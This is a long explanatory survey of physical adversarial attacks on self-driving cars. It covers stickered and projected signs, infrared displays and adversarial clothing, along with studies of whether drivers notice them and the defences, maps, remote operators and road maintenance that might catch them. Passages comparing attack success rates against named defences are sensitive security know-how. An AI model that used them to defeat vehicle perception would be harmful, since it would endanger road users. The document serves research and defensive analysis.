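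Most of the 57 people who saw the stop-sign video noticed neither the failure nor its cause. When asked what had happened, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, and three said that something was wrong with the sign. The sign may have been too small in the video for the pattern to be visible, and human drivers overshoot stop signs so often that the car's behaviour may have looked normal. On average, neither group believed that an attack had caused what they saw.

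Some drivers in virtual reality noticed an altered sign without suspecting that anyone had tampered with it. One switched to manual control after seeing what looked like a black hole in the sign, and guessed the sign was broken. Another noticed a shadow on a sign and considered it normal.

A driver can prevent a crash without suspecting an attack, because braking stops the car even if the driver wrongly blames ice. Suspicion matters more afterwards, since a driver who blames ice or a software fault has no reason to warn others about the patch and may use the same driver-assistance feature on the same road the next day.

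### Predicting that the car will misread it

Even a driver who sees an odd sign may expect the car to cope with it. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people also rated whether a self-driving car's AI would recognise the sign or find the lane lines, and whether it would drive safely. They trusted the AI less than they trusted human drivers, but their average ratings for it were above the midpoint of the scale for both altered pictures.

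They were more confident about the dirty road than about the altered stop sign. They may have been judging the car by their own experience, since a dark patch on the road rarely stops a person from seeing where the lane goes. The two road pictures also differed in other ways, such as the size of a truck, so the comparison between them is less reliable.

*Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022) found that people overestimated AI's ability to recognise a maliciously altered stop sign. That study used one sign and one visible type of alteration. The team's later survey, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covered 11 kinds of sign and analysed answers from 166 people.

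Each sign appeared in four versions: unaltered, with digital noise that people can hardly see, with a visible adversarial pattern, and with its pixels scrambled. People rated how well they could identify the sign and how well they thought current AI technology could. The table gives the average of the two ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version of the sign | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.16 |
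| Faint digital noise | 6.16 |
| Visible adversarial pattern | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

The low rating for scrambled signs suggests that people were paying attention. But they didn't expect an adversarial pattern to make a difference, whether or not they could see it. They also expected AI to recognise signs better if the signs were important for safety, although a classifier doesn't prioritise those signs unless it is designed to.

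Garcia and colleagues call this overtrust, because the AI algorithms they had in mind should misread every attacked image. But the question was about "current AI technology" in general, and production cars have done much better. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a car-park roof, four cars displayed the altered signs in 84 of 90 runs. So a rating of about 6 out of 7 may be roughly right for a production car, even if people gave it without knowing about the weakness. More worryingly, a visible pattern did not lower their expectations at all. Seeing the pattern would not alert a driver who thinks this way in the few cases where the attack works.

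### Taking over in time

Most of the evidence on whether people would take over from the car is what they said they would do. Both groups in Zhang and colleagues' video test said they would take over, and the group that saw the crash was more certain. But participants answered after watching the whole video, so that group already knew the car would crash.

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and looked at its driver-assistance screen. When shown a still image of an adversarial patch from earlier research, which had used a large patch on the back of a truck, 80% said they would take over driving. The researchers' own attack altered the camera feed digitally and put nothing on the road. Nobody who watched the videos of its two faintest versions said they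 would take over.

The 80% figure shows that a big patch on the vehicle ahead is conspicuous. It doesn't measure how many drivers would react on a motorway, because the researchers had just asked the participants to look for anything abnormal enough to make them take control.

In the virtual-reality study, 37 of 89 people (42%) took control at the adversarial sign on the first drive. The researchers then explained adversarial attacks, showed examples that differed from those in the test, and repeated the drive. On the second drive, 57 people (64%) took control. The number who correctly reported that the car had misbehaved at the third junction rose from 57 to 75.

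The improvement may not be due to the training. By the second drive, people had already seen the car run the third stop sign, and the signs came in the same order again. The study had no group that repeated the drive without training, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from practice. Even after the lesson and the practice, more than a third of people did not take over.

Takeover rates also varied by attack: 81% for patterns that imitate a shadow on the sign, 70% for faint digital noise, 58% for FTE and 52% for SLAP. SLAP drew some of the longest looks but had the lowest takeover rate of these four. These rates seem inconsistent with the overall takeover rate of 42% on the first drive. If equal numbers of people saw each sign, the average would be above 42% even if nobody had taken over for RP2, the remaining attack. The rates may come mainly from drives after the training,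 or they may leave out people whose results the researchers treated as outliers.

Drivers also need time to react. The shadow study and Zhou and colleagues both use 2.5 seconds as an average reaction time for a driver supervising an automated system. A car at 30 mph travels about 33 metres in that time and needs about 15 metres more to stop, even with hard braking, so the driver has to start reacting almost 50 metres before the stop line.

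A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake will probably react too late. At the gentler braking rate that Wang and colleagues tested, the car normally starts to slow down about 26 metres from the line. If it doesn't, it will cross the line in less than two seconds, and even a driver who reacts in one second will have less than 13 metres left.

An alert could give the driver more time. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 34 of the 43 people who saw the crash wanted some kind of alert, and 20 of the 57 who saw the stop-sign video wanted the car to point out the stop sign. Displaying detected signs is more useful than an alert against a hiding attack, because a car can't warn the driver about a sign it hasn't detected. If the car normally shows each stop sign well in advance, as Tesla's display does with its red stopping line, a missing symbol can alert a driver who looks at the screen.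 *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, used a driving simulator to study whether explanations help drivers understand attacks and take over.

Safety systems don't necessarily warn the driver early enough. When Zhou and colleagues ran their digital attack on a real car behind a mock vehicle, the emergency-braking warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision.

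### Volunteers and real drivers

The studies of human observers measured different parts of this process, and mostly with pictures or videos.

| Study | What people saw | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign study, 2022 | An altered stop sign | Prediction |
| Survey of car owners, 2023 | Still images and a simulated video | Seeing, suspicion, prediction, stated intention to take over |
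| Virtual-reality drives, 2024 | Three stop signs on a simulated road | Seeing, takeovers in the simulation |
| Sign survey, 2025 | Still images of 11 kinds of sign | Prediction |
| DiffSign, 2025 | Still images | Whether artwork looked like a real sign or an everyday object |
| Cruise-control study, 2025 | A still image of a patch, in a parked car | Stated intention to take over |
| Shadow stripes, 2026 | Simulated videos | Seeing |

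These volunteers had little to do except look. A driver who has used an assistance system for months without trouble may be talking, eating or looking at a phone when the car reaches an altered sign. Real drivers would therefore probably notice changes less often than the volunteers did, especially brief or subtle ones.

Simulation can also make a pattern harder to see than it would be on a real road. In the pilot tests for *Avara*, many people couldn't make out the pattern on the adversarial sign, so the researchers brightened the scene and cut the car's speed from 45 to 30 mph. Participants often began to brake when they saw a red sign in the distance, then paid it little attention as they got closer. This habit would help against a hiding attack, because drivers would respond to the stop sign even if they didn't notice the pattern on it.

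The virtual road had no other cars or pedestrians, and the shadow videos had no traffic. This kept people's attention on the signs and stripes but removed the distractions of a real street. The participants were also fairly young, with everyone in the virtual-reality study between 18 and 45 and most in the shadow study in their twenties.

None of the seven studies tested pedestrians, cyclists, passengers or the drivers of nearby cars. A pedestrian at a crossing might notice that a car isn't slowing down and step back without looking at the sign. The driver behind a car that brakes for a false sign has less chance to prepare, because they have no reason to expect a stop when only the car ahead detects a stop sign in the picture.

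### A sticker, a half-second projection and infrared light

The longer an attack lasts, the more people can notice it. Suppose that 2,000 people pass a stickered sign each day and that each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 18% on the first day and 75% by the end of a week. At the same reporting rate, the chance is 0.1% for a projection that only ten people are in a position to see.

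The real figure for a sticker could be much lower, because people's reactions aren't independent. If a pattern looks like graffiti to one driver, it will probably look like graffiti to the next thousand. Attack designers rely on this. The RP2 stickers imitated graffiti, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes perturbations that look like stains, snow or faded paint. People can easily see these changes but have little reason to think about them, as with McAfee's taped speed limit sign.

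A pedestrian projected onto the road for half a second would look very strange to anyone watching. But the image that reliably fooled a Tesla in 2020 lasted only 0.42 seconds, about a sixth of a driver's 2.5-second reaction time. By the time the driver responds, the image has gone and the car is braking for no visible reason. The driver can press the accelerator, but may well conclude that the software is faulty. None of the seven studies tested whether people notice such a short image, or whether they can say afterwards what it was.

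Drivers cannot see a pattern displayed in infrared light. They see a normal stop sign, perhaps with the faint blur of a spinning display in front of it. The only cues that the car has missed the sign are a missing symbol on its screen and the absence of braking. An attentive driver can still read the sign and is well placed to stop, so the attack mainly endangers drivers who rely on the car to detect the sign.

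### When nobody is driving

The driver of a supervised car who notices a mistake can brake within seconds. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi may also see that the car isn't braking for a stop sign, but has no pedal to press. People outside the car can keep out of its way, but they can't correct its mistake either.

When someone in a driverless car notices an altered sign, it mainly helps people who pass the sign later. That person has to decide the sign is worth reporting and contact the cars' operator or whoever maintains the road. Until the operator or maintainer acts, every vulnerable car that passes can make the same error. If the attack was a brief projection, the car's behaviour may be the only thing left to report.

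People can usefully report an altered sign without suspecting an attack. The driver who thought a sign with a black hole in it was broken could have reported it as damaged. But none of the seven studies examined whether people would do so, and people who notice damage may not report it. A field test could put harmless stickers on signs, with the road authority's permission, and count how many people pass before someone reports them.

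## Detection and defence by vehicles, fleets and road authorities

A robotaxi's software has to prevent the first mistake at an altered sign, because the company that runs the car and the road authority usually find out about the sign later, if at all. Once they know, they can keep other cars from making the same mistake.

### Training on attacked images, and removing patches

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the correct labels, to the pictures a model learns from. A detector trained on thousands of stop signs with adversarial patterns gets better at detecting new ones, and the defence adds no computing time on the road. But the model may learn to resist only the kinds of attack it trained on.

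Other defences clean the image before it reaches the detector. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because computed patterns often contain a lot of fine, high-contrast detail. Segment and Complete (SAC) removes suspected patches, which it finds with a separate neural network trained to recognise them.

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared these defences on a small version of the YOLO detector. They added patterns digitally to photographs and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, misidentified it or put the box around it in the wrong place. The table gives some of the attack success rates.

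| Pattern and target | No defence | Trained on attacked stop signs | LGS | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 pattern on a stop sign | 70% | 15% | 49% | 70% |
| Smooth pattern on a stop sign | 38% | 9% | 41% | 38% |
| Square patch on a person | 59% | 65% | 30% | 12% |
| Rectangular patch on a person | 69% | 68% | 56% | 64% |
| Patch on a car | 91% | 61% | 65% | 64% |

Training the detector on attacked stop signs protected stop signs but not people. SAC worked well against a square patch on a person but had no effect on the stop-sign patterns. LGS made the smooth pattern slightly more successful and lowered the detector's accuracy on ordinary pictures. An attacker who knew which defence a car used could choose a pattern that the defence handles badly.

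A small test with a real sign was more encouraging. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a training method meant to make sign classifiers more robust. The researchers stuck two printed bars on a 35 mph sign, photographed it from four distances and ran the pictures through four classifiers. The classifiers read the sign correctly 6 times out of 16 after ordinary training and 12 times after training with the new method. But the longest distance was only 4.6 metres, and the attack was not designed against the retrained classifiers.

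### One outfit against nine defences

Clothing is a harder test because the pattern covers most of the body. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested nine defences on the detector Faster R-CNN. They computed one pattern against the undefended detector and another against three versions at once, one undefended and two with different defences (AT and FNC in the table). They made a shirt and trousers from each pattern and filmed two people turning in circles while wearing them. The table shows how often the detector failed to find the wearer.

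| Defence | What it does | Outfit designed for one detector | Outfit designed for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| AT | Trains on images with faint noise | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Filters areas of dense, sharp detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the image | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | Suppresses sharp detail | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | Finds and repaints areas of dense detail | 78.9% | 87.5% |
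| APE | Finds and limits unusual signals inside the network | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | Finds and removes patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | Limits strong signals inside the network | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The second outfit succeeded in at least 64.8% of images against every defence. SAC and NAPGuard, which look for patches, made no difference. Adversarial training stopped the first outfit almost completely, so an attacker who didn't know about that defence would probably have failed. The defence was much less effective once the designers included it in their computation.

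The size of the pattern seems to explain much of this. In a separate digital test, Zhang and colleagues put flat patches of different sizes on pictures of people. FNC kept the detector's average precision above 53% at the usual patch size, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. It no longer helped against a patch 1.5 times as wide that was computed with FNC in mind. The wider patch had the same number of adjustable pixels, so its larger area must have caused the failure.

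Defences that remove patches have a further problem with clothes. Blanking out a small patch on someone's chest leaves the head, arms and legs for the detector to find, but blanking out a patterned shirt and trousers removes most of the person. A network trained to find small patches also may not mark a whole outfit as a patch.

### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the model's answer. One such defence, PatchCleanser, covers part of the image with a blank square, called a mask, runs the classifier on what remains, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one will completely cover any small patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

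Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, with 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. The defence certifies an unaltered image $x$, whose correct label is $y$, if

$$f(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y \quad\text{for all } 1\le i\le j\le 36$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and $x\odot m_i\odot m_j$ is the image with masks $i$ and $j$ applied. The classifier has to be right for all 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations, including those in which both masks are the same.

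To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image and mask 8 covers it. With mask 8 in place, the classifier gives the correct answer whatever the second mask hides. If another mask leaves the patch exposed and produces a wrong answer, adding mask 8 restores the correct one. The software therefore overrules the majority only when a dissenting answer stays the same under every second mask, which only the correct answer does.

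Road signs are difficult to certify because a mask over the centre can hide the digits, making 30, 50 and 80 signs look alike. With an ordinarily trained classifier, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the 2,000 test images. When Saxena and colleagues trained the classifier on masked images, the share rose to 60.0%. But with this defence in place, the classifier misread about one unaltered sign in 16, compared with about one in 125 for the ordinary classifier with no defence.

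The guarantee is also limited to a single square patch of up to 2.4% of the image, or about 12 centimetres across on a 75-centimetre sign that fills the picture. It doesn't cover two separate stickers, a full-size poster or a projection over the whole sign. It also doesn't cover the two bars on the 35 mph sign, which took up about 19% of its surface. The proof applies to a classifier, so it doesn't help if the detector never finds the sign. The software may also have to run the classifier hundreds of times for each image.

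### Checks for inconsistency

A car can also look for signs of an attack in the way its models, cameras or successive frames disagree. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared two models that process the same image. One draws boxes around objects, and the other marks the exact pixels that belong to each object. The consistency score is

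$$C=\frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}}+C_{\text{seg}}}$$

where $C_{\text{det}}$ is the share of the first model's objects that the second model also finds, with the same label and in the same place. $C_{\text{seg}}$ is the same share the other way round. If the models find 10 and 8 objects and agree on 6, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 0.67. The software raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

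Chen and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 99.9% for detection, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. This figure doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the detection threshold. For one pair of models, a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms and one of 0.2 would miss attacks.

Most of the test images had digital noise over the whole picture, which disrupted many detections at once, but a sticker might hide only one sign. If both models find the same 19 objects and only one misses the stop sign, the score is still 0.97. If both miss it, the score is a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues say their method also detected a physical patch aimed at traffic signs, so the problem may be smaller in practice than in this example.

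*AD$^2$* (2026) describes a model that compares images from cameras with overlapping views, and successive frames from each camera. This comparison should work well when an attack disturbs one camera. Every camera facing a sticker records it, so the comparison would help against stickers only if their effect changed with the viewing angle or from frame to frame.

Checks that compare frames over time can also fail if a patch's effect lasts long enough. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that patches caused errors lasting six to eight frames on average in vision-language driving models. A rule that accepts an answer after three to five matching frames would therefore accept the wrong one. *AdvSerial* (2026) presents a pattern against pedestrian detectors that also defeated a system that combines several frames, though that system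 had filtered out the less consistent effects of other patches. NAPGuard flagged the pattern in only 1 of 525 real-world images.

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, makes it harder for an attacker to compute a consistent pattern. It uses random numbers to generate ten slightly different detectors for each frame and scrambles the pixels differently for each detector. An attacker can know the whole method but not the random numbers. In the digital tests, AdROD cut attack success rates to between 9% and 29%, depending on the pattern and target. When the researchers designed a new stop-sign pattern with knowledge of the defence, the success rate rose only from about 20% to 26%.

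Running ten detectors all the time cut the speed from 67 frames a second to 5 on the small computer Wu and colleagues used, so they built a version that normally runs one detector and watches for signs that vanish. As a car approaches a sign, the sign should grow in the image until it leaves the picture at the edge. If a tracked sign disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the software starts the extra detectors.

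The researchers tested both versions outdoors on a printed stop-sign pattern. The undefended detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the system missed the sign in an average of 2.5% of frames with the ten detectors always on and 5.8% with the on-demand version. The defences were less effective in recordings from a separate vehicle at 20 km/h, where the always-on version cut one pattern's success rate from 76% to 31% and the on-demand version cut it to 35%.

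The outdoor pattern had no effect beyond 12 metres, so a car at 30 mph could have detected the sign before it reached its minimum braking distance of about 15 metres. In simulated drives at up to 40 km/h, the car never missed the stop with the always-on version and missed it only rarely, at the top speed, with the on-demand version. However, the on-demand version can't react to a sign the car has never detected, so a pattern that works from the start of the approach would not trigger it. Neither version defends against false signs.

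### The phantom detector and the cost of false alarms

Nassi and colleagues built a defence against false signs that uses only the camera. When the car's main detector finds a sign, four small neural networks each judge one aspect of it:

- The context network looks at the surroundings, with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign would normally be there.
- The surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the picture.
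- The light network checks whether the sign is unusually bright.
- The depth network uses the way the scene shifts between frames, because near and distant objects move by different amounts as the car drives.

Another network combines the results and classifies the sign as real or phantom. In tests, the system detected 99.4% of phantoms and raised no false alarms.

The training pictures showed real signs at night and signs projected on nine surfaces. A stop sign on a digital billboard has no bricks or leaves behind it, so the system would have to rely more on the other three networks. The system is also unsuited to detecting stickers, because a stop sign with stickers on it is still a real sign where one would be expected.

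A false alarm from this detector could make the car ignore a real sign. If a car passes 300 real signs a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the car would have three false alarms a day, or about 1,100 a year. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would have 9,000 a day.

Now suppose that one sign in 100,000 is a phantom and that the system detects 99% of them. The probability that an alarm is correct is

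$$\frac{0.99\times 0.00001}{0.99\times 0.00001+0.01\times 0.99999}\approx 0.001$$

The fleet would meet nine phantoms a day and detect nearly all of them, but only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct. If the cars ignored every flagged sign, they would ignore about 1,000 real signs for each phantom. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, they would ignore ten real signs for each phantom.

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the rate is this low. The phantom detector's test set had 5,108 images, some of them phantoms. Even if all of them had been real signs, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.06% would have had about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. In the example fleet, that rate would mean 540 false alarms a day. A car could respond more cautiously, by slowing down and checking its map or lidar, but it would still do so far more often for real signs than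 for phantoms.

### Comparing signs with a shared map

The defences described so far can act before any car makes a mistake. A fleet's shared map can do this too if it already records the sign, and its other main use is to pass on what one car has found to the rest of the fleet.

Waymo (2020) says that its maps include stop signs and speed limits, and that its cars compare the maps with live sensor data. When a car detects a change, it uploads the data automatically. The company then shares the change with the rest of the fleet, sometimes after its mapping staff have checked it. Waymo describes this as a way to keep up with roadworks and new road layouts, and doesn't discuss attacks.

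If stickers prevented a car from detecting a mapped stop sign, the sign would appear to be missing. An employee looking at the picture would see both the sign and the stickers. But if the system accepted the change without a human check, it could delete the sign from the map, and other cars that failed to detect the sign could no longer rely on the map instead. Waymo doesn't say which changes its staff check.

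The map company HERE says in *How location reasoning helps AI agents make reliable real-world decisions* that its confidence in a change grows as more cars report the same discrepancy. In one case, several cars detected a sign that a construction crew had added to divert lorries, and HERE updated the map in under 24 hours.

Checking whether cars' reports agree filters out random errors, but a sticker may cause the same error in every car that runs the same software. If ten cars all read a 35 mph sign as 85, their reports would appear to confirm a new limit. A projected image may mislead one car for half a second, and when the next cars detect nothing, the system may dismiss the first report as a mistake. A map also can't help much with adversarial clothing, since pedestrians have no fixed position on it.

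### Remote staff

Robotaxi companies employ staff who can advise cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote staff only answer requests from the cars and do not monitor them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

This arrangement suits a car that is uncertain. A successful attack may make the car confident in a wrong answer, and it then has no reason to request help. Even if it does, a car at 30 mph travels more than 13 metres each second, so advice is likely to come too late to prevent it from running a stop sign. Remote staff are more likely to help when a false sign has stopped the car in the road.

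Passengers are another possible source of reports. The office of US Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published letters from robotaxi companies about their remote staff. Tesla wrote that both the car and its riders can request help, and that riders can talk to an operator. A passenger who noticed the car ignore a stop sign could tell an operator at once, though the car would already have passed the sign.

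Remote staff can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject advice from remote staff. All seven companies in the senator's inquiry refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't judge how many difficult cases reach a person.

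### Inspecting and repairing signs

Road authorities rely heavily on reports from the public, and their response depends on how serious the damage looks. Cincinnati promises that crews will respond to a fallen or missing stop sign within a day (*Street Sign*). Mississauga, Canada, promises to investigate any reported damage within 24 hours (*Report a damaged traffic sign*). San Francisco allows more time, inspecting a reported sign within one to five business days and aiming to start repairs within 30 calendar days (*Report an issue with a parking or traffic sign*).

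Road authorities may not treat an adversarial sticker as urgent damage, because people can still read the sign. The City of Minneapolis' *Traffic sign issue* page tells residents to call 911 if a stop sign is down, but to report a sign partly covered by graffiti as graffiti, not as a sign fault. Graffiti-style stickers would count as graffiti under this policy. The City of Elk Grove, California, replaces vandalised signs when the message is partly or wholly illegible, according to its *Traffic Signs and Pavement Markings Maintenance* page. A crew that applied this rule strictly could inspect a sign with an adversarial sticker and leave it in place.

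Routine replacement is too slow to protect vehicles from altered signs. Elk Grove replaces its regulatory and warning signs every 7 to 10 years. According to the City of Springfield's *Sign Maintenance* page, last updated in 2012, the Massachusetts city had more than 20,000 signs, and replacing damaged ones kept three employees busy full time. To inspect every sign once a year as well, each employee would have had to visit about 27 signs every working day.

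Repairing an altered sign quickly reduces the number of cars that misread it, but can't prevent errors that happen before the repair. Suppose 2,000 cars pass a stickered stop sign each day and 1% of them misread it. There would be 20 errors if the sign were repaired after one day and 600 if it were repaired after 30 days.

Cars could report damage faster than residents do. Da Costa reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Now Double as Pothole Detectors for Waze, Cities* that Waymo began a pilot programme in April 2026 that sends pothole locations to the navigation app Waze and to city repair crews in five areas. Most cities still depend on residents to report potholes, according to Fox News' *Waymo teams up with Waze to spot potholes faster*. The pilot doesn't cover signs. To report an adversarial sticker, a car's software would have to recognise that something was wrong with the sign, which the attack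 may prevent.

### Evidence in recorded video

An attack on a camera has to reach the camera, so the car's video can contain evidence even when the roadside doesn't.

| Attack | What remains at the scene | What the car's video would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker, poster or written sign | The object, until someone removes it | The object |
| Clothing | Nothing after the wearer leaves | The pattern and the wearer |
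| Projection or billboard image | Nothing after it ends | The image, perhaps for only a few frames |
| Sunlit stripes | The panel, until someone removes it | Stripes that may look like ordinary sunlight |
| Infrared display | The display, until someone removes it | Coloured light, if the camera has no infrared filter |
| Pulsed light | Nothing after the lamp has gone | Frames that are too dark or too bright, without a clear cause |

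The video is useful only if the company saves it and someone has a reason to watch it. Tesla told Senator Markey that data from its robotaxis can be accessed only after a safety-critical event, with the user's consent or when the law requires it. A crash would presumably count as a safety-critical event, but a car that ran a stop sign at an empty junction might not record one, because its software never detected the sign.

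A clear picture of a stickered sign doesn't prove that the stickers caused a car's error. To test this, an investigator could run the saved frames through the same version of the car's software, first as recorded and then with the stickers edited out. If the software detected the sign only in the edited frames, the stickers would be the likely cause.

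## Who might attack, with what effect, and by what simpler means

An attacker can stop or mislead a self-driving car by much easier means than computing an adversarial pattern. Protesters have immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones, and anyone can knock over a stop sign. Whether a physical adversarial attack is worth the trouble depends on what the attacker wants. A protester wants people to notice, for example, while someone planning a crash may want it to look like a software fault.

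### Four scenarios

| Scenario | Likely aims | What the attacker needs | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign hidden at a junction | Targeted harm, reckless prank | Access to the sign and a pattern that works on the car's software | Cover, remove or knock over the sign |
| Speed limit misread | Prank, embarrassing a carmaker | Access to the sign, and perhaps only tape | Put up a different number |
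| Phantom pedestrian on a fast road at night | Targeted harm, insurance fraud | A projector or screen near the road, but no knowledge of AI | Put a solid object in the road |
| False lane line | Targeted harm, disruption at one place | Access to the road or the light falling on it, and sometimes a copy of the driving software | Paint an ordinary line or move roadworks cones |

A hidden stop sign leads to a crash only if the car doesn't detect it in time, the driver doesn't brake, and someone is in the way. On a supervised car, the attack would most likely have no effect. Altered signs rarely fooled the production cars in Wang and colleagues' tests, and a driver can still read a stickered sign. A robotaxi with the sign on its map would probably stop too, but a temporary stop sign would be a greater risk because it may not be on the map. If the attack did work, it would most endanger people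 crossing the junction, who have no reason to expect the car to drive through.

The effect of altering a speed-limit sign depends on whether the car reads the limit as too high or too low. If a supervised car reads it as too high, the driver sees the wrong number, and the car speeds up only if the driver accepts it or has already set the car to follow the limits it reads. A robotaxi can check the number against its map. A limit misread as too low is harder for the software to dismiss, because roadworks often lower the limit temporarily, and a car that slows sharply on a fast road endangers the driver behind. McAfee's researchers found a simpler method themselves when they replaced their computed stickers with a strip of black tape.

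A phantom pedestrian is also mainly a danger to the traffic behind. A car at 70 mph that brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, loses only about 7 mph in half a second, but about 27 mph in two seconds if it keeps braking after the image has gone. If it stops completely and the car behind brakes equally hard, they will collide unless the gap between them in seconds is longer than the second driver's reaction time. A driver who is one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 16 metres more room to avoid a collision.

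Nassi and colleagues made a Tesla brake for a projected pedestrian, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues used a repeating pattern, but neither group tested a car at motorway speed. A robotaxi with lidar would have good evidence that the road was clear, but one that relied on cameras alone would not. Westword, a Denver newspaper, describes three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars. In two of them, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo, one standing in traffic and the other slowing to turn. Neither crash involved an attack, but both show that a slow or stationary car can be deadly for people outside it.

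Insurance fraudsters already stage rear-end collisions, and could conceivably do so by making a self-driving car brake. But they can simply brake their own car, and a projected image might appear in the self-driving car's video.

A false lane line gives a supervising driver very little time to react. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it leaves the lane in 1.8 seconds, less than the average reaction time of 2.5 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel may feel the drift and correct it sooner. A robotaxi that has the lanes on its map should be harder to mislead. Oncoming drivers and cyclists are most at risk. An attacker could also paint an ordinary line in the wrong place, which needs no computation and could mislead human drivers as well.

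### The argument for knocking the sign over

The best-known criticism of research on adversarial stop signs appears in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton University. They criticised papers that proposed defences against very small changes to an image and justified them on security grounds, and asked whether a real attacker would ever be limited to such changes.

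An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign doesn't need to keep the change to the sign small. They can deface the sign heavily, cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues point out that even the stickers on the 2017 stop sign were far from subtle, and took much more effort and expertise than any of these methods.

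Taking down a sign also works better than using a computed pattern, which may fail on an unfamiliar model, in different light or from another angle. Light and angle make no difference once the sign is on the ground, so the researchers gave this "attack" a success rate of 100%.

Signs also fall over in the wind, and some junctions are missing signs they should have. A self-driving car therefore has to cope safely with a missing stop sign even if no one attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues add that a classifier is not obviously better if it resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

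The 100% figure describes what a camera can detect, not what the car does. A robotaxi with the sign on its map may stop even if the sign has been removed. The argument also applies mainly to hiding attacks, since knocking over a sign can't make a car stop where there was never a sign. A simple way to do that is to display a printed stop sign, like the one on the T-shirt that seemed to stop Waymo cars in Arizona.

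### Three replies

One reply is that an altered sign can still look valid to people, so it may go uncorrected for longer than a missing sign would. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable change may give an attacker time and deniability. The evidence supports this part of the reply, since drivers who notice something odd rarely suspect an attack, and a city may treat stickers as graffiti.

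But the extra time may not make up for the lower success rate. Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass a junction each day. If someone knocks over a stop sign there and a crew replaces it after one day, 2,000 vehicles pass without a sign. If stickers stay on the sign for 30 days, 60,000 vehicles pass them. If 5% of those vehicles use software that reads stop signs, and the attack succeeds 6.67% of the time, as it did on the four production cars Wang and colleagues tested, about 200 vehicles miss the sign. The stickers would affect as many vehicles as the missing sign only if half of all vehicles used such software.

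The attacks in those tests succeeded on only one of the four cars, so a sticker might affect almost every car of one model and none of the others. The calculation also makes stickers look more effective than they are compared with removing the sign, because a supervising driver can see a stickered sign and brake but can't see a missing one.

The second reply is that a projection leaves nothing behind and can be timed for one victim, whereas knocking over a sign affects everyone who passes. The 2020 billboard test on a Tesla supports this, although it gave no success rate and most projections are weak in daylight.

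Someone who wants to stop a particular car can also drive in front of it. Projecting an image adds deniability, which would matter to someone who wanted to cause a crash and escape blame, but not to a protester.

The third reply is that one weakness may affect every car that runs the same software. Computed patterns seem to work consistently when they work at all, as in Morgulis and colleagues' track tests. But both that team and Wang and colleagues tested only one car of each model, so their results support the idea without proving it.

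A shared weakness would still be very unlike a remote hack. An attacker who broke into a company's servers might reach thousands of cars at once, but stickers affect only the cars that pass them, and the attacker has to visit each junction. The manufacturer can also remove the weakness from the whole fleet with one software update if someone discovers it. The third reply is most worrying for robotaxis, because a company may run thousands of identical cars in a few cities, and nobody on board can brake.

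### Cones, crowds and eggs

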